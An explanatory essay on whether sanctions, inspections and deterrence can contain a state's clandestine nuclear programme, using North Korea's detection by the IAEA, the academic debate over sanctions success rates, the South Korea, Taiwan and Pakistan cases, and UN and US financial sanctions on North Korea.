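# Whether sanctions and deterrence can contain a state's dangerous technology programme without war

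## What a clandestine weapons programme is and what other states can do about it

A clandestine weapons programme is a state's secret effort to build a weapon that it has promised not to build, or that other states do not want it to have. The best-documented cases are nuclear, since nearly every government has signed a treaty on nuclear weapons and an international inspectorate checks compliance. Governments that discover such a programme can protest, bargain, cut off trade, make threats, sabotage the plants or bomb them. People have long argued about how much the steps short of bombing achieve, usually with North Korea as the main example.

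North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1985, which committed it not to make a bomb. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. The United States proposed UN sanctions and considered air strikes in 1994, then settled for a deal. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and North Korea went on building weapons despite them. In April 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke in Seoul of "a few dozen warheads", Euronews (2026) reported. No state has attacked North Korea over the programme. Other governments knew of the violation some thirteen years before the first test, and at least one of them had the aircraft to destroy North Korea's nuclear plants, so neither ignorance nor lack of means explains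 why they did not stop the programme.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which cannot fuel a bomb, and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with a different atomic mass) that sustains a chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them by their slight difference in mass, typically by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges.

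A common light-water power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 per cent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Weapons-grade uranium is typically enriched to 90 per cent or more, but uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent and could be made into a bomb at that level, given enough material and skill. The same kind of plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, so a civilian enrichment programme always leaves some room for suspicion.

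Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays, and it stays in the spent fuel until someone dissolves the fuel and separates out the plutonium. This step, called reprocessing, uses ordinary chemistry, but the material is so radioactive that the work needs a large shielded building. North Korea began with this route, using a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, and a reprocessing plant that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

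The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture, and the agency uses them to plan its inspections. Analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, think both are far too high. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they repeat an earlier proposal to cut them by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. If they are right, a state could divert enough material for a bomb without reaching the amount that inspectors aim to detect.

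Once a state has the nuclear material for a bomb, other states have little time to react. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components takes seven to ten days. It takes one to three weeks from pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the other necessary facilities exist and that the engineers have already practised with substitute materials. Building reactors, enrichment halls and reprocessing plants takes years, and other states have time to react during that period.

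It is also when they have something to see. Hans Blix, who then headed the IAEA, explained why in a briefing to the Security Council in April 1993 (IAEA 1993). A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. One significant quantity would therefore leave about 1,600 cubic metres, well over half an Olympic swimming pool, and that waste has to go into purpose-built storage.

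Satellites can also detect construction. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that satellite images captured a new extension to the plant between mid-September and late October 2026. The images show the building's shell, but inspectors would have to determine how many centrifuges are inside and what they produce. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

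### What the treaty asks, and who enforces it

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and undertakes, under Article II, not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). In return, Article IV affirms its right to peaceful nuclear energy and to take part in exchanges of equipment and know-how, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

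Article III obliges non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The state declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with records, measurements and samples, leaving seals and cameras in place between visits. They check whether the declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Completeness is much harder to establish, because inspectors have to look for plants the state has not declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme through the 1980s while under IAEA inspection. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that widens access to undeclared places in the states that accept it. The agency also expects the risk of early detection to deter cheating, though its glossary describes this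 effect as "essentially non-quantifiable".

The agency has little power to punish violations. When its inspectors report one, its Board of Governors, made up of a few dozen member states, calls on the offender to correct it and reports the matter to the Security Council. The board can also withdraw technical assistance, but that is a mild penalty for a country determined to build a bomb. The Council can impose binding sanctions and authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Those five are also the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, and they seldom want the same thing. The response to a violation is therefore a political choice made by governments with their own interests in the accused country.

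### How inspectors caught North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. Fischer (1997) writes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from his history of the agency, that the Soviet Union had reportedly made joining a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. New members have eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea's took effect only on 10 April 1992, more than six years after it joined.

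On 4 May North Korea submitted its first inventory. To the IAEA's surprise, the list included a 5-megawatt reactor that North Korea had built itself, two much larger ones still under construction, and a reprocessing plant. North Korean officials showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said they had separated all of it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste, and by July the results no longer fitted the story. Their method rests on radioactive decay. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which turns into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing strips the americium out, so the clock restarts near zero on the day of separation. After *t* years the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is close to

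2^(*t*/14.35) − 1

which comes to about 5 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after three. Material separated in 1991 and material separated in 1989 thus look plainly different in a laboratory in 1992. The share of plutonium-240 gives a further check, because it rises with the time the fuel has spent in the reactor.

*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) reports that the analysis pointed to three rounds of reprocessing between 1989 and 1991. The declared waste also did not match the declared plutonium. Blix compared the two to mismatched gloves, which meant there had to be another pair somewhere.

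The size of the missing stock is less certain than some accounts suggest. Peh and Park cite an estimate by IAEA officials of 7 to 14 kg, but Blix told the Security Council that the analysis could not distinguish grams from kilograms. The agency's formal finding, the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), is equally cautious. By the agency's measure, 14 kg is enough for one bomb and most of a second, while a few grams would amount only to a laboratory experiment. In a United Nations conference document of 1995, North Korea gave an innocent explanation, saying that its scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank and that the inspectors had miscalculated. The IAEA had already heard North Korea's explanations at length by early 1993 and judged them inadequate.

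North Korea's reprocessing waste could have settled the question. In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building near the reprocessing plant and saw a single storey containing military equipment. American satellite photographs taken during construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At another site someone had spread earth, erased the road and planted trees. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally asked for a special inspection of both places, the agency's first such request for an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unconnected with its nuclear work, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council voted, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to honour its obligations.

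Peh and Park use this episode to defend the NPT against critics who treat North Korea as proof that the treaty failed. They argue that neither the treaty nor the IAEA ever had powers of enforcement, and that one fair test is whether they expose violations, which they did well in this case. The Council's resolution rested on the agency's technical finding rather than on any one country's intelligence, and the finding gave American diplomats a firm basis for negotiating.

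The argument seems right for 1992, although the reprocessing took place while North Korea's safeguards agreement was overdue, so the inspectors were reconstructing something that had already happened. Detection has been less reliable in other cases, as Peh and Park acknowledge. Between 1994 and 2002 the inspectors' mandate covered little beyond the frozen plants at Yongbyon, and they missed a covert enrichment programme. Iranian opposition groups, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Even in North Korea, American satellites pointed to the waste sites. Detection works well where inspectors can take samples and a government with good intelligence chooses to share it, but it is much weaker without access.

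### The programme by date

- **December 1985:** North Korea accedes to the NPT.
- **1992:** Its safeguards agreement enters into force in April, and by July inspectors find discrepancies in its declaration.
- **March 1993 to October 1994:** North Korea gives notice of withdrawal, then suspends it one day before it would take effect. In May 1994 it unloads the reactor's fuel in a way that ruins the evidence of past plutonium production, and in June it leaves the IAEA. The crisis ends with the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States that freezes the plutonium plants.
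- **January 2003:** After the deal breaks down, North Korea declares its withdrawal from the NPT with immediate effect. It had already disabled the agency's seals and cameras, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General*.
- **2006:** It carries out its first nuclear test. More tests follow, and missiles of intercontinental range.
- **2009:** It expels the last IAEA inspectors.
- **November 2026:** Grossi tells the IAEA's board that the latest extension at Yongbyon is externally complete, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported. South Korea's unification minister had said the year before that four enrichment plants were running every day.

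### What other states can do

The mildest response is a diplomatic demand, such as the Council's invitation of May 1993. The next step is bargaining, in which other states offer fuel, reactors, recognition or a promise not to attack if the country halts its programme. Controls on what the country can buy are stronger, and sanctions are stronger still. Sanctions restrict trade, finance, travel or technology to change a state's conduct or limit what it can do. Secondary sanctions extend the penalty to third parties that do business with the target. States can go further by threatening force, sabotaging the programme or attacking it openly. Governments often combine several of these responses, and four terms help distinguish their purposes.

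Denial means withholding the materials, money or knowledge that an act requires, so that it fails or takes longer. For example, Article III of the NPT bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. Denial does not depend on changing a government's mind, because even a determined government is held up if it cannot buy the parts, at least until it learns to make them or finds another seller.

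Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make the act not worth doing. The accused state can use deterrence too. When the United States proposed UN sanctions in June 1994, North Korea repeated an earlier warning that sanctions would mean war.

Compellence is the use of threats to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing. Peh and Park recount that before North Korea signed its safeguards agreement, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Georgii Kunadze, threatened to end arms sales, oil and nuclear fuel supplies, and work on a power plant unless North Korea complied with the NPT. North Korea did sign, though it said it would do so only if the pressure stopped. Compellence is generally harder than deterrence because a government that yields to it has to give up something in plain view, and can't claim, as a deterred government can, that it never meant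 to act.

A preventive war is one started to stop a rival from becoming stronger, when the rival is not about to attack. The June 2025 attacks on Iran are a recent example, if one accepts that Iran was not about to strike. That September, the IAEA's Director General said the attacks still dominated the agency's work (Grossi, 2025, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). Iran's representative named the United States and Israel as the attackers (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*).

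Whether these measures "contain" a programme depends on whether that means stopping it, delaying it, limiting its size, or deterring the use of what it produces. For North Korea, the answer is different for each. Nobody stopped the programme, but Peh and Park judge that the 1994 deal delayed it.

Fischer's figures give a rough way to judge the size of North Korea's arsenal. The smaller of the two unfinished reactors, rated at 50 megawatts, was due in 1995 and could have yielded 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. Thirty years at that rate would have meant 150 to 300 warheads, compared with the few dozen Grossi estimates. The comparison is crude because the reactor might have run late or badly, and it cannot separate the effect of outside pressure from North Korea's own limits. Still, the arsenal is much smaller than the plans of 1992 implied, though it may not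 stay so as enrichment expands. North Korea has never fired a nuclear weapon at anyone, which is consistent both with successful deterrence and with its never having intended to.

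## How economic sanctions are meant to stop a programme, and how often they do

Economic sanctions can hold back a weapons programme in three ways. They can deny it parts, materials or money. They can damage the country's economy until its government decides that the programme is not worth the harm. And the prospect of sanctions can deter a government from starting a programme. People who argue about whether sanctions "work" often fail to distinguish between these, although each would leave different evidence.

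Denial works if it hampers the programme, even if the government concedes nothing. The signs are late construction, output below plan, and engineers having to make domestically what they would rather have bought. But it is hard to know what the programme would have produced with free access to foreign suppliers, since a slow programme may simply be badly run.

When sanctions work through economic pressure, a government chooses to stop a programme it could have continued, and does so after the sanctions have begun to hurt. The best evidence that sanctions caused the decision is a record of what the government's leaders told one another at the time, and the next best is the order of events. If a government endures sanctions for years and then gives way a week after a military threat, the threat is the more likely cause.

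When the threat of sanctions works, there is no programme and nobody imposes sanctions, so researchers have very little to observe. They have to compare many countries instead. If the threat matters, states with a lot to lose from sanctions should start fewer programmes than similar states with little to lose, and the gap should appear once the threat becomes believable.

In a dissertation on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, Jacob (2023) similarly distinguishes sanctions that limit a programme's resources from sanctions that change the motives behind it, and finds that sanctions have at times played "a significant intermediary role" in ending programmes. Most published success rates are cruder because they count concessions, mainly by governments already under sanctions. They therefore measure economic pressure and capture little of the effect of the other two mechanisms.

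### What the success rates count

The most quoted estimate of how often sanctions succeed comes from a catalogue of cases that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, researchers at an economics institute in Washington, built up from the 1980s. In the 1990 edition, they counted 40 of 115 cases since 1914 as successes, or about 34 per cent. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the third edition, extended the catalogue to 174 cases and still found success in about a third.

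*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts a product of 9 or more as a success. A "somewhat successful" result (3) to which sanctions made a "modest contribution" (3) therefore counts as a success. A case in which the country fully achieved its goal (4) but sanctions made only a minor contribution (2) scores 8 and does not count.

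The political scientist Robert Pape thought this much too generous, and in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) he rechecked the 40 successes against a stricter test. The target had to concede a significant part of what the sanctioning country demanded, the concession had to come after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and there had to be no more credible explanation, such as a war or a coup. He concluded that force had decided 18 of the cases and that in 8 the target had made no meaningful concession. Another 6 were commercial disputes, mostly about compensation for seized property, and 3 were too unclear to classify. That left 5 successes out of 115, a little over 4 per cent. Without the cases he thought did not belong in the catalogue, the rate was 5 out of 85, or 6 per cent.

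The two sides interpret the Rhodesian case differently. Britain and the UN imposed sanctions on Rhodesia's white minority government in 1965, and the catalogue counts them as a success because minority rule ended in 1979. Pape points out that the sanctions had little effect on the economy for ten years. The government sought a settlement only after guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese weapons.

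Elliott replied in 1998 that the catalogue measured whether sanctions had contributed to an outcome, and that Pape had judged it as though it measured whether they had caused the outcome. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Both questions are reasonable, but Pape's is closer to what a government hoping to avoid a war needs to know, because sanctions that succeed only when an army is also advancing cannot replace the army.

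A weakness of Pape's recount is that it could only lower the success rate, because he checked each of the 40 claimed successes but did not look for missed successes among the recorded failures. He also excludes embargoes meant only to weaken a country's military, because they aren't an attempt to change its mind. That is sensible for his purposes, but it means his figure of under 5 per cent does not measure denial, and export controls that delayed a bomb by ten years would not count as a success.

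Neither figure applies easily to nuclear programmes. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott filed non-proliferation under "modest" changes of policy, alongside human rights, and counted 17 successes in 51 attempts in that group. Giving up a bomb is not a modest change for a government that thinks its survival depends on one. Only three of the 40 successes concerned nuclear materials, too few to support a percentage, and Pape judges each differently. He accepts South Korea in 1975 as a success, rejects Taiwan in 1976, and calls Canada's 1977 suspension of uranium sales to Japan and the European Community indeterminate, because there is no evidence that the buyers had ever done what they promised not to do.

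Pape tested whether heavier sanctions work better. He found eight cases in which the target lost at least 4.6 per cent of its national product. Only one, India's pressure on Nepal in 1989, was a clear success, and Nepal's loss was the smallest of the eight. In another, Lesotho gave in to South Africa, but South Africa was also sending commandos across the border. A regression on the whole set showed no significant link between economic loss and success. Iraq lost 48 per cent of its national product for more than five years in the 1990s and, on Pape's account, did not give in.

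He gives several reasons. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as their country's interests, and they often blame foreigners for the hardship. A competent administration finds substitutes and uses smugglers. Rulers can also shift the hardship onto people with no power, as in Rhodesia, where black incomes fell under sanctions while white living standards rose. These reasons apply especially to a weapons programme, which takes up a small part of the economy and which a government can protect while everyone else goes without.

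Pape also found that successful sanctions tend to work quickly. In the eight cases he coded as clear successes or as too mixed to call, the target conceded after 14 months on average, while the cases that ended in force lasted 30 months. He took this as evidence against the claim that sanctions need time. It also fits the idea that governments inclined to give way do so early, and some may do so before sanctions are imposed, which would leave no case to record.

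### The states that give up early

The political scientist Daniel Drezner developed this idea with a simple model. One government threatens to cut off trade unless another meets a demand. If the target refuses, the first government must either back down or impose the sanctions, which cost both sides money. When both know exactly what the other will do, and they can divide the thing in dispute, sanctions should never happen. The target will concede at once if it prefers that to sanctions, and if the first government knows the target won't concede, it has no reason to make the threat.

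Governments do impose sanctions, so the model's assumptions cannot always hold. One side may misjudge the other's resolve, or the demand may be all or nothing. Drezner's own explanation is that adversaries who expect more disputes are afraid to concede, because a concession now would weaken them in the next one. He expects a long deadlock between such states. On any of these accounts, the easy successes come when sanctions are only threatened, and the sanctions that governments impose are mostly aimed at stubborn states.

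Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, looked for evidence in American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment. Officials in these fields have to announce threats through formal procedures, so there is a record of threats that never led to sanctions. He used 195 cases that other researchers had already coded.

| Subject of dispute | Cases | Success when only threatened | Success when imposed |
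|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

The United States threatened sanctions but did not impose them in 69 per cent of the cases. Across all 195 cases, the difference in success is very unlikely to be due to chance, but for trade disputes alone it falls just short of statistical significance, even by a lenient test.

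None of these cases involved weapons, so we should not expect the threat of sanctions to end two-thirds of nuclear programmes. Pape would object that a government in a trade dispute is only trying to maximise wealth, whereas one building a bomb has accepted that it will be poorer. Drezner answers that higher stakes would lower the overall success rate without changing the stage at which successes occur. That seems right but incomplete. He also admits that the bias could run the other way, because governments may avoid threats they expect to fail.

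Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's catalogue contains very few threats of this kind. Drezner counts only five cases in it that ended before any sanctions began, and the compilers coded four of them as complete successes. Two of Drezner's five, South Korea in 1975 and El Salvador in 1987, are also among the five successes that remained after Pape's recount, so threats alone produced a good part of even that short list.

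The political scientist Nicholas Miller applied the argument to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made sanctions against would-be nuclear states credible, and the United States began to impose them regularly. Governments considering a bomb now had to take the risk of sanctions into account. Miller argues that countries that relied on the United States for trade or defence had the most to lose and did not pursue one. The governments that still did were insulated, inward-looking regimes that had already decided they could withstand sanctions, so American sanctions against them usually failed.

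Miller tested this with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset on American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had not been effective at halting programmes already under way, but had deterred states from starting them and so helped reduce the rate of new programmes. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The profile adds that a country's likelihood of abstaining was closely correlated with its dependence on the United States.

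Leaving out the states deterred by the threat of sanctions could make the policy look much less effective than it is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20 states are tempted to build a bomb. Faced with the threat of sanctions, 14 decide not to. The other 6 go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and 1 of them stops. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives 1 success in 6, or 17 per cent. But if all 20 would have gone ahead without the policy, it stopped 15 of 20, or 75 per cent.

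The higher figure is correct only if all 14 would otherwise have gone ahead. Some of them may have considered the idea without ever meaning to build anything. If *n* of them would have stayed out anyway, they belong in neither the successes nor the total, and the true rate is (15 − *n*) / (20 − *n*).

| Of the 14, how many would never have built | Programmes otherwise going ahead | Stopped by the policy | True success rate |
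|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 7 | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 14 | 6 | 1 | 17% |

If 10 of the 14 are idle dreamers, the policy is still three times as successful as the record suggests, but if all 14 are, it is no more successful. The example also assumes that the one state that stopped under sanctions did so because of them.

Miller can't observe intentions, so he relies on the pattern across countries, which has other possible explanations. A state that depends on the United States for its defence has more to lose from a quarrel, but it also has American protection and therefore less need of a bomb. Both would make dependent states abstain, so Miller can't determine from a correlation between dependence and abstention which is responsible. Miller himself notes that dependent states are also more likely to respond to norms the United States promotes.

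India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and over the next few years the main supplier countries tightened their rules on nuclear exports. Some of the fall in new programmes may therefore be due to these tighter rules. Only a couple of programmes have begun since 1980, so any statistical result about them rests on very few countries.

Still, the evidence could have contradicted the argument. If sanctions had no deterrent effect, and dependence made no other difference, allies of the United States should have gone on starting programmes about as often as other states, but they did not. ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, published a roundtable on Miller's later book in which Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence". It seems fair to conclude that the threat of sanctions deterred some states, that the published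 success rates leave them out, and that nobody knows how many there were.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan

Countries that had started a programme before the American threat became credible make a better test, because there is less doubt that they wanted one. South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on the United States for their defence, were developing ways to obtain plutonium in the mid-1970s.

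South Korea dropped its plan to buy a reprocessing plant from France after the United States and Canada threatened it with sanctions. The sanctions were never imposed, so they did no economic damage. Pape calls the causes of the decision "quite unclear" and credits sanctions only because he had no firm evidence for another cause. South Korea may have worried less about losing loans and reactor fuel than about losing the protection of the United States, which had troops there to deter the North. The case is still a good example of a threat that worked early, since a country can give up a plant it hasn't yet bought much more easily than one where its scientists already work.

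Taiwan is often listed beside South Korea as a success, and Brown University's profile of Miller includes it among the states that started a programme and then held off. In August 1976 the United States said it would hold up a shipment of nuclear fuel, and licences for two new power reactors, unless Taiwan stopped reprocessing. Early in 1977 Taiwan dismantled the one reprocessing facility it had acknowledged. According to Pape, who relies on newspaper reports from the period, however, it carried on in secret at a larger one until 1988, by which time it had enough plutonium for at least ten weapons. A spy revealed the work to American intelligence, and in March 1988 Taiwan closed the plant and handed over the plutonium.

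Pape therefore codes the sanctions of 1976 as a failure. He found no evidence of an economic threat in 1988, and suggests that Taiwan gave up because China had repeatedly threatened to invade if Taiwan deployed nuclear weapons, or because the United States may have hinted that it would withdraw its commitment to defend the island. The United States had also run a covert sabotage operation against Taiwan's nuclear research from 1975 to 1978, which makes the effect of the sanctions even harder to judge. Economic pressure seems to have led Taiwan to hide its work, but Taiwan's dependence on American protection more plausibly explains why the programme ended. Miller would count that as a success because his idea of dependence includes security, but it would not show that trade measures alone are enough.

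Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, uses case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that a credible threat can halt an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. This fits his finding that sanctions rarely stop programmes begun since the late 1970s, because the governments that started them had fair warning of sanctions.

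The threat of sanctions can fail when it stops being credible, as it did with Pakistan. Pakistan's leaders decided to build a bomb after losing a war to India in 1971, and India's nuclear test in 1974 gave them another reason. In 1979 the United States cut off aid under its new laws. At the end of that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States came to rely on Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the sanctions, and aid resumed while Pakistan went on enriching uranium. The United States cut off aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998.

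In Drezner's terms, the United States had made a threat and then backed down because carrying it out would have done too much harm to its other interests. The waiver spared Pakistan the choice between American help and the bomb during the years when it was still building one. Other governments could also see that a country useful enough to the United States might escape punishment. Steady sanctions might still have failed, since Pakistan kept its programme going through both cut-offs and had a nuclear-armed enemy next door.

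### When sanctions are likely to work

The conditions for deterring a programme fit into one line of algebra. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from a Washington think tank, lists three of them. The government must believe that sanctions will follow, the sanctions must cost more than the bomb is worth, and the government must believe that it can avoid them by holding back. Let *B* be the value of the bomb to the government and *C* the cost of sanctions. Let *p* be the chance of sanctions if it builds and *q* the chance of sanctions even if it doesn't. Building is worth *B* − *pC* and restraint is worth −*qC*, so a government that reasons this way will hold back only if

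(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *B*

Real governments don't calculate this neatly, but the inequality shows why even very heavy sanctions may have no effect. If the target expects to be punished whatever it does, *p* equals *q* and the left-hand side is zero however large *C* is.

Dependence on the sanctioning country raises *C*, and it is the factor with the best evidence, both from Miller's statistics and from the cases of South Korea and Taiwan. The evidence for dependence on trade alone is weaker. Pape thought it ought to help, but the only examples he could find were Nepal and Lesotho, small landlocked countries where he saw other explanations for the result. Dependence for defence probably matters more, but the United States can threaten to withdraw protection only from countries it protects.

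An early threat helps because *B* tends to grow with time. A state that gives up a programme before it starts only has to drop a plan, but ten years later it has to close plants, disperse its scientists and perhaps retract public statements about national pride. Drezner's and Miller's figures both support making threats before the target has committed itself. But other states must then either make the threat with little proof of what the target is doing or make it to everyone in advance through a general law, as Congress did.

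Agreement among the major powers matters most clearly for denial, since an embargo on a part achieves little if another country sells the same part. The evidence that agreement helps economic pressure is more mixed. *Serious About Sanctions*, a post-Cold War essay in The National Interest, argues that the disappearance of the Soviet Union improved the odds of success because there was no longer a "black knight" to replace the aid that the United States withheld. Pape argued that sanctions fail mainly because modern states are tough, and so doubted that cooperation would make much difference. Still, other buyers make a state harder to pressure. When Western governments sanctioned Russia in 2022, China and India bought much of the oil that European refiners gave up.

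That kind of trade matters to would-be nuclear states even when it has nothing to do with weapons. A government that can sell to China instead of Europe faces a smaller *C*, so it may no longer be among the states that Miller thinks the threat deterred. The United States can respond with secondary sanctions on the buyers, but penalising a bank in a small country is much easier than penalising the main banks of a large one. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that American non-proliferation policy is losing its effect because the balance of power is moving against the United States, its domestic politics are polarised and its legitimacy has declined. If they are right, the deterrent that Miller describes, using data that end in 2000, depended partly on American dominance at the time.

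A credible promise to lift sanctions keeps *q* low. CNAS calls this condition crucial and often overlooked, citing the sanctions expert Richard Nephew's observation that a government has little reason to change its behaviour once it concludes that almost nothing will satisfy the countries punishing it. Sanctions that serve many purposes are prone to this problem, because a country that gives up its centrifuges may remain under sanctions for its missiles or its treatment of prisoners. American presidents also have trouble binding their successors. One reviewer in the ISSF roundtable asked whether the policy could survive party polarisation, and cited Donald Trump's reversal of the nuclear deal with Iran as proof of how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by a president of the other party. A government that offers to stop its programme in return for relief therefore has to consider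 who will win future American elections.

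## What sanctions did to North Korea's programme

By Miller's reasoning, North Korea was a poor target for economic pressure. It hardly traded with the United States, had no American protection to lose, and had already tested a bomb when the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006. Over the next eleven years the Council outlawed most of North Korea's foreign trade. Trade figures clearly show the damage to the economy, but the effect on the number of weapons is much harder to judge, because nobody knows how many North Korea would have built with more money, and estimates of how many it did build differ by a factor of more than two.

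### From weapons parts to whole industries

At first the UN Security Council mostly tried to keep weapons and the parts to make them out of North Korea. Resolution 1718, passed five days after the first nuclear test, barred countries from selling North Korea heavy weapons or anything on the Council's lists of nuclear and missile parts. It also banned sales of luxury goods, a small penalty for the elite. The Council tightened these controls after the second and third tests, in 2009 and 2013, but did not restrict ordinary trade.

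In 2016 the UN Security Council began targeting North Korea's income. Resolution 2270 banned the country from selling coal, its largest export, except for "livelihood purposes". Nobody could tell which coal qualified for the exemption, and China bought about 22.5 million tonnes that year, more than in 2015. In November 2016 the Council replaced the exemption with an annual limit of about a third of that amount, and nine months later it banned all North Korean coal exports.

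| Resolution | What prompted it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | First nuclear test | Heavy weapons, nuclear and missile parts, luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 1874, June 2009 | Second test | Nearly all North Korean arms exports; cargo searches; a Panel of Experts to investigate violations |
| 2094, March 2013 | Third test | Bulk cash, and financial services that could help the programme |
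| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth test and a satellite launch | Coal and iron, with the livelihood exemption; gold, rare earths, aviation fuel |
| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth test | Coal limited to 7.5 million tonnes or about $401 million a year, whichever is lower; copper, nickel, silver, zinc |
| 2371, August 2017 | Two intercontinental missile tests | All coal, iron, lead and seafood; no increase in workers abroad |
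| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth test | Textiles; new work permits; refined oil limited to 2 million barrels a year |
| 2397, December 2017 | Another intercontinental missile test | Refined oil cut to 500,000 barrels a year and crude limited to 4 million; no machinery, metals or vehicles for North Korea; workers to go home within two years |

China and Russia voted for every one of these. The US government calculated that the bans covered more than 90 per cent of North Korea's reported 2016 exports. The final limit on refined oil was almost nine-tenths below the 4.5 million barrels a year that American officials thought the country had been importing. But China, though willing to hurt North Korea, would not risk its collapse, and the limit on crude was close to what China was already sending through a pipeline across the border. That limit prevented crude imports from growing but did not cause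 a shortage.

In the last resolution the Council also promised to tighten the oil limits if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in 2022, and the United States proposed lower limits that May. China and Russia vetoed the proposal.

### How a penalty in Washington reaches a bank in China

American financial measures began a year before the UN's. In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern", alleging that it had helped North Korea circulate counterfeit dollars and launder the proceeds of smuggling. Depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's money within days. The Macau authorities took the bank over and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts.

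That was a small sum even for North Korea, but the effect was much larger because of how dollar payments work. When a Chinese trading firm pays a supplier in dollars, its bank usually settles the payment through its account at an American bank, known as a correspondent account. The Treasury can order American banks to close the accounts of any foreign bank it has named. The foreign bank then cannot handle dollars for any of its customers, so a single North Korean client could cost it far more than the client is worth. After the Macau case, banks elsewhere in Asia dropped North Korean customers without waiting for the Treasury to name them.

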